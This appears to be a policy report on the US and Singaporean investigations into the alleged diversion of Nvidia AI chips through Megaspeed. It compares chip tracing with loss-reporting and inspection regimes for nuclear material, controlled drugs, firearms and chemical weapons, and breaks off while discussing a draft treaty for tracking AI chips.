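Cutting off repairs and security updates would put more pressure on a company with no new orders, but it could also leave hospitals and banks that rent its servers with unsafe equipment. It would be better to continue security updates unless BIS has real evidence of diversion.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has threatened wider measures against governments that refuse to cooperate. Its November rule lists possible consequences for countries that "tolerate evasion", including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. Automatically cutting off a whole country would be a mistake, because it would punish every honest data centre there and could end the police cooperation that investigators depend on. It might also be ineffective.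 Only 1 percent of Nvidia's chips are in use in Singapore, so stopping shipments to the island would barely affect the much larger trade that companies there arrange between other countries. BIS would still have to find out which of those companies had bought the missing chips.

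## The Megaspeed investigation, 2024 to 2026

American officials used most of these powers on Megaspeed between 2024 and 2026. They asked its supplier for records, visited its premises, passed the case to prosecutors and finally cut off its supplies. Most of what they learned before the cutoff depended on voluntary cooperation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Megaspeed is an unusually large suspect. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons put its purchases of advanced Nvidia chips at more than $4.8 billion since June 2024. Reuters reported $13.3 billion in contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware, according to AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026). Megaspeed reportedly imported 136,000 chips, so those totals work out to about $35,000 and $98,000 per chip. The first figure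 is a fairly normal price for an H100-class chip. The second is much higher, so the contracts may include complete systems or undelivered orders.

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs published its account of the case on 12 November 2026, and the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice followed four days later. Their statements, with a few details from later testimony and reporting, give this sequence:

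| Date | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an inquiry | |
| February 2025 | | Police and customs open a separate inquiry |
| May 2025 | BIS asks Nvidia for its sales records | |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS visits the company | Police question its chief executive and take her passport |
| July 2025 onwards | Justice takes the lead in the criminal case | Police ask US agencies for help with Supermicro |
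| February 2026 | | Police return the passport for lack of evidence |
| November 2026 | BIS puts Megaspeed on the Entity List | Inquiry continues |
| December 2026 | News of subpoenas to Nvidia; Congress questions its executives | |

### The records requests

Commerce opened its inquiry after its own monitoring for diverted chips found suspicious activity, which it hasn't described. It had little other information. Most sales to Singapore and Malaysia needed no licence at the time, so BIS had no application naming the final users. With a chip registry, BIS would at least have known which warehouses to ask about.

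Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House members that US authorities first asked Nvidia for records on Megaspeed in late 2024. He didn't identify the agency, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). In May 2025, BIS asked Nvidia for records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed, which included chips that reached Megaspeed through server makers or distributors.

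The two departments call this a request and don't mention a subpoena. A request is probably enough to get sales records from a company like Nvidia. But Nvidia's files are unlikely to show where every server went after somebody resold it. BIS could have subpoenaed the American server makers and distributors further down the chain, but it isn't clear whether it did.

BIS could also have compelled Nvidia's sales staff to testify about how they had vetted Megaspeed. By December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, couldn't recall or didn't know what checks Nvidia had made, how many chips it had sold Megaspeed or why it had stopped selling to Megaspeed, according to the House Republicans' summary of his interview, reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). A chief executive may never have known such details, but the account managers presumably did, and they would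 have remembered them better in May 2025.

### The check of 24 June 2025

BIS next carried out a post-shipment verification at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. She isn't related to Jensen Huang, though he has acknowledged a close relationship with her. The American departments describe the visit as an enforcement action with Singaporean law enforcement. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs calls it voluntary and says Singapore hadn't previously known of any American interest in Megaspeed. Both descriptions could be accurate if the Singaporean officers joined a visit they had only just heard about.

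By then Singapore's police had been investigating Megaspeed for about four months, and Commerce for at least about six. They seem to have learned little from each other in that time. Much of the same evidence would have been relevant to both investigations, although the police suspected false declarations in the purchase of servers, an offence under Singaporean law, and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was looking for a breach of American export rules.

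During the visit, BIS entered the premises and spoke with the person in charge. Singapore's police could do more that day because they had compulsory powers. They questioned Alice Huang themselves and impounded her passport under the Criminal Procedure Code, since she didn't live in Singapore and might not have come back. That kept her available to them for eight months. BIS has no similar power abroad.

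Neither government gave a chip count in its statement. A count in Singapore would have found few of the servers in the police inquiry, because they had passed through to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market.

A better check would have covered every site in the same week, with Malaysia's consent. A small random sample of serial numbers would have been enough to reveal a large gap. The hard part is getting a complete list and visiting several countries before anyone can move servers between them. BIS may have tried something like this, since Warren and Coons asked officials to preserve records of inventory checks in Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia.

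### When did Nvidia stop selling?

The American departments and an Nvidia spokesperson both say the company put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) quotes the transcript of Teter's House interview, in which Teter couldn't recall a June block and described ordering one in October 2025. An Nvidia team had gone to a Malaysian site to check the equipment but couldn't finish because someone told the team that Malaysian authorities were running their own inspection and wanted everything left in place.

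If October is right, Megaspeed may have been able to keep buying for about four months after BIS questioned its chief executive. Both dates could be right if one part of Nvidia stopped sales in June and Teter later ordered a broader block. EconoTimes mentions earlier questions about whether the restriction covered Megaspeed's affiliates, which would fit this explanation. Nvidia's order and shipping records should settle this fairly easily.

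The failed visit may also explain some of the 50,000 chips that Nvidia's auditors couldn't find in late 2025. Local officials have told everyone to leave the equipment at that site alone, so it is hard to count, but it hasn't gone to China. Nobody has said how many chips were there, so this is only a possibility.

Nvidia imposed the block itself, without a government order. Gioino reports that Nvidia told the Financial Times it had never received an "is informed" letter about Megaspeed. Such a letter would have given the block a definite start date and made any later shipment without a licence a violation. BIS could also have sent one to the large server makers, which Nvidia's list didn't bind. BIS's suspicions were serious enough for an investigation the year before, so they would probably have justified the letters.

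If Nvidia had already stopped selling, a letter to Nvidia itself would have changed little that week, which is an argument for leaving the matter to the company. But a company can lift a voluntary block whenever it likes, and eighteen months later Nvidia's general counsel and its spokesperson disagreed about when this one began.

### What Singapore wanted from the United States

To prove a false declaration, Singapore's police had to show that the servers had gone somewhere other than the place declared in Singapore. The companies' own paperwork couldn't prove that, so the police asked the United States and other governments for records from the countries where the servers came from and where they ended up.

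They particularly wanted information about Supermicro, the American server maker, which they say gave them limited cooperation. On 7 July 2025, less than two weeks after the check, the police and Singapore's Attorney-General's Chambers asked American officials for help with the company. From September they repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times. They say they had received limited information or assistance by November 2026.

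Supermicro told Reuters that Megaspeed "is not and has never been a customer or end user". This may not contradict the police, because their inquiry covers several companies and an intermediary could have bought the servers. In that case Supermicro's files wouldn't contain Megaspeed's name, but they would still list the servers' serial numbers and first buyer, which the police could have tried to match to shipments into Malaysia.

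In February 2026, the police concluded that they didn't have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, barred her from re-entering Singapore and returned her passport on 26 February, and she left the same day. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

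It's impossible to say whether Supermicro's records would have changed that result, and they might have shown nothing about her personally. But American agencies had influence over Supermicro, an American company, and could have used more than persuasion. Under section 1782 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, a federal court can order a company to produce records for a foreign criminal investigation, even before anyone is charged. Formal legal assistance was also available, though slower.

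Federal prosecutors may have said little before March 2026 because they were preparing charges against Supermicro's co-founder and didn't want to reveal what they knew. That explanation is weaker for the eight months after they announced the charges. When Singapore's complaint became public, the Justice Department referred a reporter to its March announcement and the FBI didn't reply (Garekar 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*). A Singaporean minister and the US deputy secretary of state did discuss the case in Washington that week and agreed to keep talking.

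Singapore's police waited more than a year for an answer from the United States, and may not hurry with the next American request. That could hinder American investigators, who need Singapore's records more often than Singapore needs theirs.

### The hand-over to the Justice Department

After the June check, the Justice Department took the lead in the criminal investigation. Neither department said when this happened or mentioned any pause in Commerce's own work.

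*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times article that relied largely on unnamed sources. According to the article, Nvidia's lawyer, Teter, emailed the BIS agents in August 2025 and wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined to meet and forwarded the emails to Kessler. Some officials thought the contact had broken procedure and might taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its investigation.

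Commerce disputes that Kessler interfered. One of its officials told Mollman (2026, *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony*) that Kessler hadn't explicitly authorised the contact beforehand, and had told the agents to handle the case "strictly by the book" once they raised it. Teter testified that after hearing Singapore had questioned Alice Huang, he got in touch to find out what was happening and whether Nvidia could provide information.

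Two Republican House chairmen are more critical, and say in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026) that Nvidia approached the government at Alice Huang's request. Members also asked Teter whether Jensen Huang had wanted the approach made as a favour to her. Teter answered that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026).

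So far the public evidence doesn't show that Nvidia's email stopped the Commerce inquiry. The agents refused the meeting, and the only reply from Kessler that anyone has described was proper. Prosecutors also have ordinary reasons to ask an agency to pause its inquiry. A careless BIS interview could give a suspect immunity, and a civil subpoena whose real purpose is to help a criminal case invites a legal challenge. But the timing is awkward, and a supplier's lawyer who invokes the agents' boss puts pressure on them even if no one gives in. The emails and the Justice Department's request to pause should show which explanation is right.

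Whatever the reason, a pause hindered the tracing of chips. BIS could have coordinated with prosecutors and kept asking Malaysia for chip counts while the prosecutors built their case. BIS's five-year limit for bringing civil cases also keeps running, so any violations by Megaspeed in 2023 will start to fall outside it in 2028.

### Seventeen months to the Entity List

BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, seventeen months after the visit. The listing names seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Supplying them with any item subject to the EAR now requires a licence, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS gave "significant risk" of diversion as the reason but did not say that any had occurred.

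That wording makes the delay harder to explain, because officials didn't need proof of smuggling and the suspicions behind the investigation dated from 2024. The listing came 25 days after the New York Times reported on the suspected intelligence operation.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the Treasury, State and Defense Departments had urged Commerce for months to list the company. Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, told Newsweek that the listing should have happened when the investigation began, and that Commerce would not normally disregard other agencies' advice on such a matter. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, said something had gone "badly wrong" at Commerce, Mollman reports. President Trump said of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "He might have delayed it", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer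 to the Justice Department* (2026). A White House official has since told Newsweek that Trump has complete confidence in Lutnick. A Commerce spokesperson said the department had been "aggressively enforcing its rules".

The committee makes listings by majority vote. If the Treasury took part, the three departments Bessent mentions would have had three of the five votes, enough for a listing. Bessent said that "Commerce has the pen", which suggests the question may never have reached a vote. The committee's records would show whether anyone formally proposed the listing before November.

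The delay can't have had much to do with keeping the investigation secret from the suspect, as prosecutors sometimes want, because BIS agents had interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive in person. A better defence is that Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, and that much of Megaspeed's business with Chinese customers was remote rental, which was generally legal. If Nvidia's block held, the delay probably let fewer new chips through than the critics imply.

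BIS may have lost more by giving up its leverage. In mid-2025 Megaspeed was still growing and needed new chips, so BIS could have offered it a choice between an immediate listing and a full count of its chips at every site. Now that the company is listed, it has less to lose by refusing inspectors. Cooperating might still get it removed, but removal takes a unanimous vote. The listing also doesn't help locate the chips Megaspeed already has. Both countries' investigations were continuing the day after the listing (Liang 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*).

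### The subpoenas to Nvidia

At the start of December, news organisations reported that the Justice Department had subpoenaed Nvidia. Prosecutors served the subpoenas "in recent weeks", according to ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026), so some may date from November. The prosecutors want information about both Megaspeed and the alleged diversion of Supermicro's products, AsiaOne reports, citing Bloomberg.

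Prosecutors are treating Nvidia as a witness. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on television that the company wasn't a target. He also called it a "good corporate citizen," which was a little unwise while prosecutors are still waiting to read its files. A witness has to produce the same records as a suspect would, and Nvidia's status can change if those records incriminate it.

BIS could already give prosecutors the sales records it received in 2025, so prosecutors are probably seeking something more, perhaps internal emails, customer-vetting files or records of later shipments. They could have demanded these when they took over the case, roughly a year earlier. Perhaps they did, and only the latest subpoenas became public.

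PBS News reported in December on an indictment alleging that a Chinese chief executive diverted Nvidia chips on Megaspeed's behalf. The indictment seems to be very recent, because EconoTimes reported as late as 7 December that authorities had filed no charges. Part of the case has now moved from a question about unaccounted-for chips to a specific allegation of diversion, which prosecutors still have to prove.

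### Congress investigates the investigators

Congressional committees are now examining both Nvidia and the officials who investigated its customer Megaspeed. As a first step, Warren and Coons wrote to Commerce, the State Department and the White House on 11 November 2026, asking them to preserve all records of the Megaspeed inquiry, including those about its transfer or suspension. The next day, the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published a similar letter from Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, who are also investigating the approval of H200 sales to China.

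These four are Democrats in the minority, so their letter can't force Commerce to hand anything over. It does put officials on notice, which would make it much harder for them to pass off a later deletion as routine.

Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Banking Committee, has more power and has used some of it. According to Gioino, Scott told Commerce at the start of December to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Supermicro, and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter that BIS had issued since January 2025. The list would show whether BIS had warned a server maker about Megaspeed without warning Nvidia. Williams and Cirrone (2026) report in *Sen Tim Scott orders Nvidia to preserve records in China chip investigation* that Scott then ordered Nvidia's chief executive and board to preserve their records too, including internal export-control reviews, with a deadline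 of 10 December.

#### Testimony

The House committees questioned Jensen Huang under oath for eleven hours on 1 December and Teter the following day. They published both transcripts within a week, Huang's first (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). The public learned from Teter about the late-2024 records request, the October block and the unfinished Malaysian check, none of which is in the two departments' joint statement.

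Huang's testimony was less useful for finding chips. He first said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. By the end of the day, he had agreed that some Nvidia chips had reached China, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee. His reported admission was about smuggling in general, not Megaspeed specifically. At a public Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, he again testified that he now believed smuggling was happening, PBS News reported.

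Teter also told the House that he knew of no checks by Nvidia on where the H200s it had shipped to China ended up, and that he couldn't recall whether the licences required any. Because the sales were licensed, BIS had the chance to require inspections. Evans reports that Kessler had asked Teter to help work out the licence conditions, and that Teter passed drafts to prospective Chinese buyers and sent their edits back to the government. Asking buyers what they can accept is reasonable, but they will prefer fewer inspections.

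The senators have had more trouble getting testimony from Commerce. Lutnick agreed to testify and then withdrew, which Scott called "troubling and potentially telling" in a post on X. Scott also summoned Kessler and threatened to compel Lutnick to appear. The White House then said Lutnick would testify, and the hearing is due on 17 December.

#### The right to see BIS's files

Section 4820(h)(2) lets even a committee's ranking minority member demand BIS's files without a subpoena, and it covers "any information obtained at any time" under the export rules.

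Warren used this right on 23 July 2026, before the Megaspeed scandal, in a dispute about chip foundries. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration* (2026), Huawei had used a shell company to order potentially millions of chips from TSMC. A January 2025 rule was meant to prevent a repeat by making foundries presume that advanced chips need an export licence unless they have checked the customer. Warren argued that BIS had undermined the rule when it stopped enforcing the worldwide licence requirement the rule relied on. She gave Kessler until 7 August to produce the information.

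The same right would cover much of the Megaspeed file. A ranking member could ask for the sales records that Nvidia supplied in 2025, the officer's report on the June check, and any serial numbers that inspectors wrote down. These records would help show whether chips are missing.

A request under Section 4820(h)(2) may not reach the documents that would settle the argument about interference. BIS itself wrote Kessler's emails with the agents and Commerce's discussions about the Entity List, so the department could argue that it never "obtained" them under the export rules. The section also sets no penalty for ignoring a request. A senator could try to sue, but a court might not hear the case. In 2020, the D.C. Circuit allowed House committee members to sue under a similar law that lets a group of them demand agency records, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2023 after the members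 dropped the case.

Committee subpoenas have fewer of these problems, and Democrats will be able to issue them when they take control of both chambers in January. Wilcox suggested to Newsweek that subpoenas to Kessler and other senior officials could establish who decided not to list Megaspeed earlier. The administration could still claim that its internal deliberations are privileged, and such disputes often last for months or years.

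Congress also controls the Commerce Department's budget. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is in line to chair the subcommittee that funds the department, says he is prepared to withhold money from it. That would put pressure on Lutnick faster than a lawsuit would. But BIS is part of the department, and if the cut reached its enforcement staff, it would have fewer people to send to Malaysia to count the chips.

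## How missing nuclear material, drugs and firearms are traced

Commerce had to find out about Megaspeed through its own monitoring, because American export rules don't generally require companies to report missing chips. Companies that hold nuclear material, controlled drugs or firearms do have to report losses. They need a federal licence or registration to hold these goods, and they must report a loss within a short time of discovering it, even if they don't suspect a crime.

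| | Nuclear material | Controlled drugs | Firearms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Licensees with at least a gram of plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium-235 | Registered makers, distributors, pharmacies, hospitals and doctors | Licensed makers, importers, dealers and collectors |
| What they must report | Loss, theft, diversion and attempted theft | Theft and "significant" loss | Theft and loss |
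| Deadline after discovery | One hour | One business day, then a full form within 45 days | 48 hours |
| Compulsory stocktaking | About once a year or more often, above 350 grams | Every two years | None |

The last row matters as much as the deadlines, because a holder that never counts its stock may not discover a loss for years.

### Nuclear material

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, sets the one-hour deadline. Its *General Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* exempt "inventory differences", which are gaps between a plant's books and its measured stock. These gaps are normal where workers handle powders and liquids. The plant reports them with its regular inventory instead, and has 30 days to resolve any discrepancy the NRC points out. A chip regulator would similarly need to distinguish an urgent case, such as a server stolen from a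 loading dock, from a few serial numbers that don't match after a stocktake.

For every transfer of nuclear material, the sender must file a report by the end of the next working day, and the recipient must file one within ten days of delivery. If this rule covered the 40 servers sent to Malaysia, the distributor would report 40, an honest warehouse that received only 38 would report 38, and the regulator would see the gap within weeks. A dishonest warehouse would hide the gap by reporting 40. The nuclear rules partly address this for imports by requiring the recipient to test the material's identity and weight independently. The equivalent for a server would be to switch it on and check the chips cryptographically.

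Nuclear material licensees must keep transfer records until the NRC ends their licence, whereas chip exporters can usually discard theirs after five years. The deadline for reporting missing radioactive material generally depends on the amount. The eCFR's *Reports of theft or loss of licensed material* requires licensees to telephone immediately about a large loss that could expose the public to radiation, but allows up to 30 days for reporting smaller losses.

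Some nuclear sites must report a possible loss before anyone knows that material is missing. A rule reproduced by CustomsMobile applies to facilities covered by American safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate. They must telephone the NRC if containment changes unexpectedly and someone could have removed material. A broken seal on a locked rack would be a similar warning in a data centre.

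The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC subpoena records and testimony, much as BIS can. The NRC has much better access than BIS because its licensees must admit inspectors at all reasonable times, and it keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants.

### Controlled drugs

A pharmacy that discovers a theft or significant loss must notify the local office of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) in writing within one business day. *Other security controls for practitioners* (eCFR) then allows 45 days for a complete report. The DEA had proposed 15 days (Federal Register, 2023). Having two deadlines is sensible because a pharmacist may know that a bottle is missing long before learning who took it.

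A pharmacy has to judge whether a loss of drugs is significant. It should consider the quantity relative to its business, any pattern of losses, which employees had access, and whether people are likely to divert that drug. The same test would work quite well for chips. A data centre with 10,000 chips that is missing eight may have made a record-keeping mistake, but a reseller that handles 20 a month should report the same loss. However, a dishonest holder can call almost any loss insignificant.

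DEA's *Theft or Loss Q&A* explains that the supplier has to report drugs that disappear in transit, so someone is responsible for goods that have left one company's books but haven't reached the next company's. In the chip trade, a server can disappear in transit without either company having to tell BIS.

DEA investigators can subpoena records and witnesses. They generally need consent or an administrative warrant to inspect a registered pharmacy or warehouse. They can trace many drugs by package because the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires serial numbers on most prescription packages and electronic records of each sale between companies. Makers and wholesalers generally have one business day to give regulators the records for a suspect package. Street pills without their packaging are much harder to trace.

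Good records didn't prevent the opioid crisis. Manufacturers and distributors also report shipments of the riskiest drugs to a DEA database, which recorded about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012. Distributors sent nearly nine million hydrocodone pills in two years to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the DEA had been slow to respond and hadn't made enough use of its data. BIS has lost track of some of its own end-use checks, so it could easily repeat this mistake with a chip registry.

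### Firearms

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) regulates gun dealers under the U.S. Code's *Licensing* section for firearms. A licensee must report a lost or stolen gun to ATF and the local police within 48 hours. ATF's *Reporting theft or loss of firearms* rule requires the sender to make the report if a carrier loses the gun. Federal law does not require private owners to report lost or stolen guns.

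A trace usually starts when police find a gun at a crime scene:

1. The police send its description and serial number to ATF's National Tracing Center.
2. The centre asks the manufacturer or importer which wholesaler or dealer bought it.
3. It follows the sales records from one licensee to the next. Each has at most 24 hours to answer.
4. The dealer looks up the first retail buyer and gives ATF the name.

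ATF (2026) says tracing a gun often takes only hours. Its tracing centre handled nearly 640,000 requests in the 2024 fiscal year, according to ATF. The number of missing chips isn't an obstacle in itself, because Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is similar to one year of gun traces, and a single trace could cover all eight chips in a server.

A firearm trace stops at the first retail sale because private sellers generally don't have to keep federal records. Chip traces would have the same weakness wherever a server passed to a trader outside the reporting system. Still, the last recorded buyer is the obvious person to question.

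ATF's *Fact Sheet* says the centre may legally trace a gun only for a law enforcement agency conducting a genuine criminal investigation. That is easy to show for a recovered crime gun, but under the same rule a chip that is merely unaccounted for might not qualify, even though a quick trace could show that nobody had committed a crime.

ATF can inspect a dealer's stock and records without a warrant once every 12 months to check record-keeping. It can also do so when it needs to trace a particular gun in a criminal investigation, or during a reasonable inquiry into someone other than the dealer. The licensing section contains no subpoena power, but ATF can demand any required records by letter, and prosecutors can use a grand jury. ATF doesn't have enough staff to visit most dealers every year.

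#### The ban on a central gun registry

Congress has deliberately kept these records scattered. Since 1986, federal law has barred new rules that would move dealers' records to a government facility or establish "any system of registration of firearms, firearms owners, or firearms transactions". Gun-rights supporters feared that the government could use a list of owners to confiscate guns. The law still lets ATF trace particular guns in criminal investigations.

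Congress has reinforced the ban through spending laws. ATF can't spend money on centralising dealers' sales records. Dealers who close must send their records to ATF within 30 days, but ATF can't search them electronically by a person's name. It also can't require dealers to take a physical inventory. This badly weakens the 48-hour rule, because a dealer may not learn that a pistol disappeared three years ago until ATF calls to trace it.

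ATF partly works around the ban with a system that searches participating dealers' electronic records by serial number but leaves the data with the dealers. Chip sellers might prefer this to a central registry because they could keep their customer lists to themselves. But BIS couldn't use it to add up the chips a buyer had received from different sellers, and a dishonest distributor would control the records BIS searched. The ban doesn't apply to chips, and the fear behind it matters much less when nearly all the owners are companies.

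### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors compare a site's books with its measured stock. They call the difference material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium starts the year with 500 kilograms, receives 300 and ships 280. According to its records, 520 kilograms should be left, but the staff measure 516.

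MUF = 500 + 300 − 280 − 516 = 4 kilograms

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount with which it can't rule out someone making a bomb. A plant that can't account for 4 kilograms, half that amount, may not have lost any, because some plutonium sticks to pipes and filters, and every scale and chemical test has some error.

If the combined errors have a standard deviation of 3 kilograms, a plant where nothing was stolen will still show a gap of at least 4 kilograms about 9 percent of the time. To limit false alarms to 5 percent, inspectors would have to set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 4.9 kilograms. A thief who took that much would have a 50 percent chance of escaping notice. For a 95 percent chance of an alarm, the loss would have to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, or about 9.9 kilograms in total, which is more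 than enough for a bomb.

The problem grows with the size of the plant. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant was designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. With a measurement error of 1 percent, a typical allowance for such plants, the annual uncertainty would be about 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and more frequent checks.

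Some shortfalls are never fully explained. In 1965, American officials found that a fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, couldn't account for more than 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Waste and residues in the equipment probably explain part of the loss, but investigators never established whether someone had stolen the rest.

Chips are much easier to account for than nuclear material measured in bulk. A data centre that starts with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000, ships 500 and counts 11,460 at the end is missing 40, with no measurement error. Each of the 40 also has a serial number. A power reactor is a better nuclear comparison, because inspectors there count numbered fuel assemblies and expect the material unaccounted for (MUF) to be zero.

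A chip count can match the records even when chips are missing, because a smuggler can replace 40 new chips with 40 old or broken ones. Inspectors therefore have to match the chips' identities as well as the totals. Chips can't get stuck in pipes as nuclear material can, so the innocent explanations for a gap are mostly clerical, such as failing to record that chips were scrapped or returned to the manufacturer. Other companies' records can confirm these explanations.

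### Special inspections and North Korea

Routine IAEA inspections mostly cover nuclear material that the state has declared. If the agency thinks the state's information and routine inspections aren't enough, it can ask for a special inspection, which may include places that routine inspections don't cover. The state has to agree to the access, but the IAEA's Board of Governors can declare the inspection urgent and report a refusal to the UN Security Council.

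North Korea let inspectors in from 1992 under a safeguards agreement. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel in a single operation in 1990. But the make-up of the plutonium and waste in the inspectors' samples suggested several operations, so North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it declared. American satellite photographs also showed two undeclared sites that looked like waste stores.

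On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's director, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear work. The Board gave it a month to comply, but on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which in May called on North Korea to let inspectors do their work.

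North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze North Korea's known plutonium programme but postponed any visit to the two sites, and the inspectors never got in. The country left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The right to demand an inspection therefore didn't lead to one, but it did produce a clear refusal and a formal finding within about seven weeks of the request. BIS, by comparison, took seventeen months to list Megaspeed after visiting it. Governments had little other leverage over North Korea, which already had its reactor and fuel. A data-centre company that wants to buy next year's chips has more to lose by refusing.

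Chip investigators would struggle to build the kind of case Blix had. Radioactive material leaves traces, so a swab from a workbench can show what workers handled there years earlier. Servers leave no chemical trace in a warehouse after a company moves them out. Investigators would have to look for electricity bills, network logs and delivery records, which a company can delete or forge more easily than it can remove radioactive traces from a plutonium plant.

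#### Two hours' notice

After the North Korean case and the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, the IAEA's Board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it has to declare much more, including nuclear research and the manufacture of certain equipment, and give inspectors access beyond its declared nuclear material. The usual notice is 24 hours. Inspectors already visiting a site can ask to see any building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. The state can cover or remove sensitive information first, but has to offer inspectors another way to answer their question.

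Two hours' notice would be excellent for a chip inspection. Staff could hardly remove a thousand chips in that time, and the Supermicro defendants would have had much less time to relabel their alleged dummies. But notice is that short only when inspectors are already on site, and few chip inspectors ever are. States can also stop cooperating. Iran, which had applied the protocol voluntarily, stopped in 2021.

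### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand an inspection of any site, declared or not, in another member's territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the inspections, must send a team unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The accused state may not refuse the inspection outright.

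The state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspection team reaches the country. After the team arrives, the state has up to 36 hours to bring it to the edge of the site and up to 108 hours to let it inside. Meanwhile, the inspectors can watch the exits and check departing vehicles. The state can protect secrets by covering equipment or limiting the team to randomly chosen rooms.

No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection in almost thirty years. The United States has publicly accused other members, including Russia and Iran, of breaking the convention, but it hasn't requested an inspection of any of them. An accuser may have to reveal its intelligence to direct inspectors to the right building. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can say it was cleared and may demand an inspection in return. The threat of inspection may deter some cheating, but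 we can't tell how much without any inspections to study.

The delay would be a more serious problem for chips than for chemicals, because chemical agents can contaminate a building for a long time, while servers leave no residue. Monitoring the exits would therefore matter more than searching the building, but it can begin only after the accused state has been warned.

### A treaty that would track chips

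In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, published a draft treaty that borrows from nuclear safeguards, the Chemical Weapons Convention and other arms-control agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than humans. The paper acknowledges that the political will for this doesn't exist yet, but the draft is useful here because it details how governments would account for nearly all the world's AI chips.

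The proposed register would cover any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Each country would have 120 days to move these clusters into declared facilities and register them by location, type, quantity and, where available, serial number, and would then update the register every 90 days. Two eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at the limit, so an owner could keep them without declaring them. A B200 counts as roughly 2.3 H100s, so a single server with eight of them exceeds the limit.

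The controls on movement are stricter than anything in the gun or drug rules. A country would have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips, even within its borders, and wait for approval from an international technical body. Inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would count as working until that body had certified its destruction, which would prevent smugglers from writing off good chips as scrap. These rules would create a lot of paperwork for a data centre that replaces 45 faulty chips a year.

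Inspectors would monitor new chips from the factory until they are installed in a declared facility, and production would stop at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor. This approach suits chips because so few companies make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips.

#### Finding hidden chips

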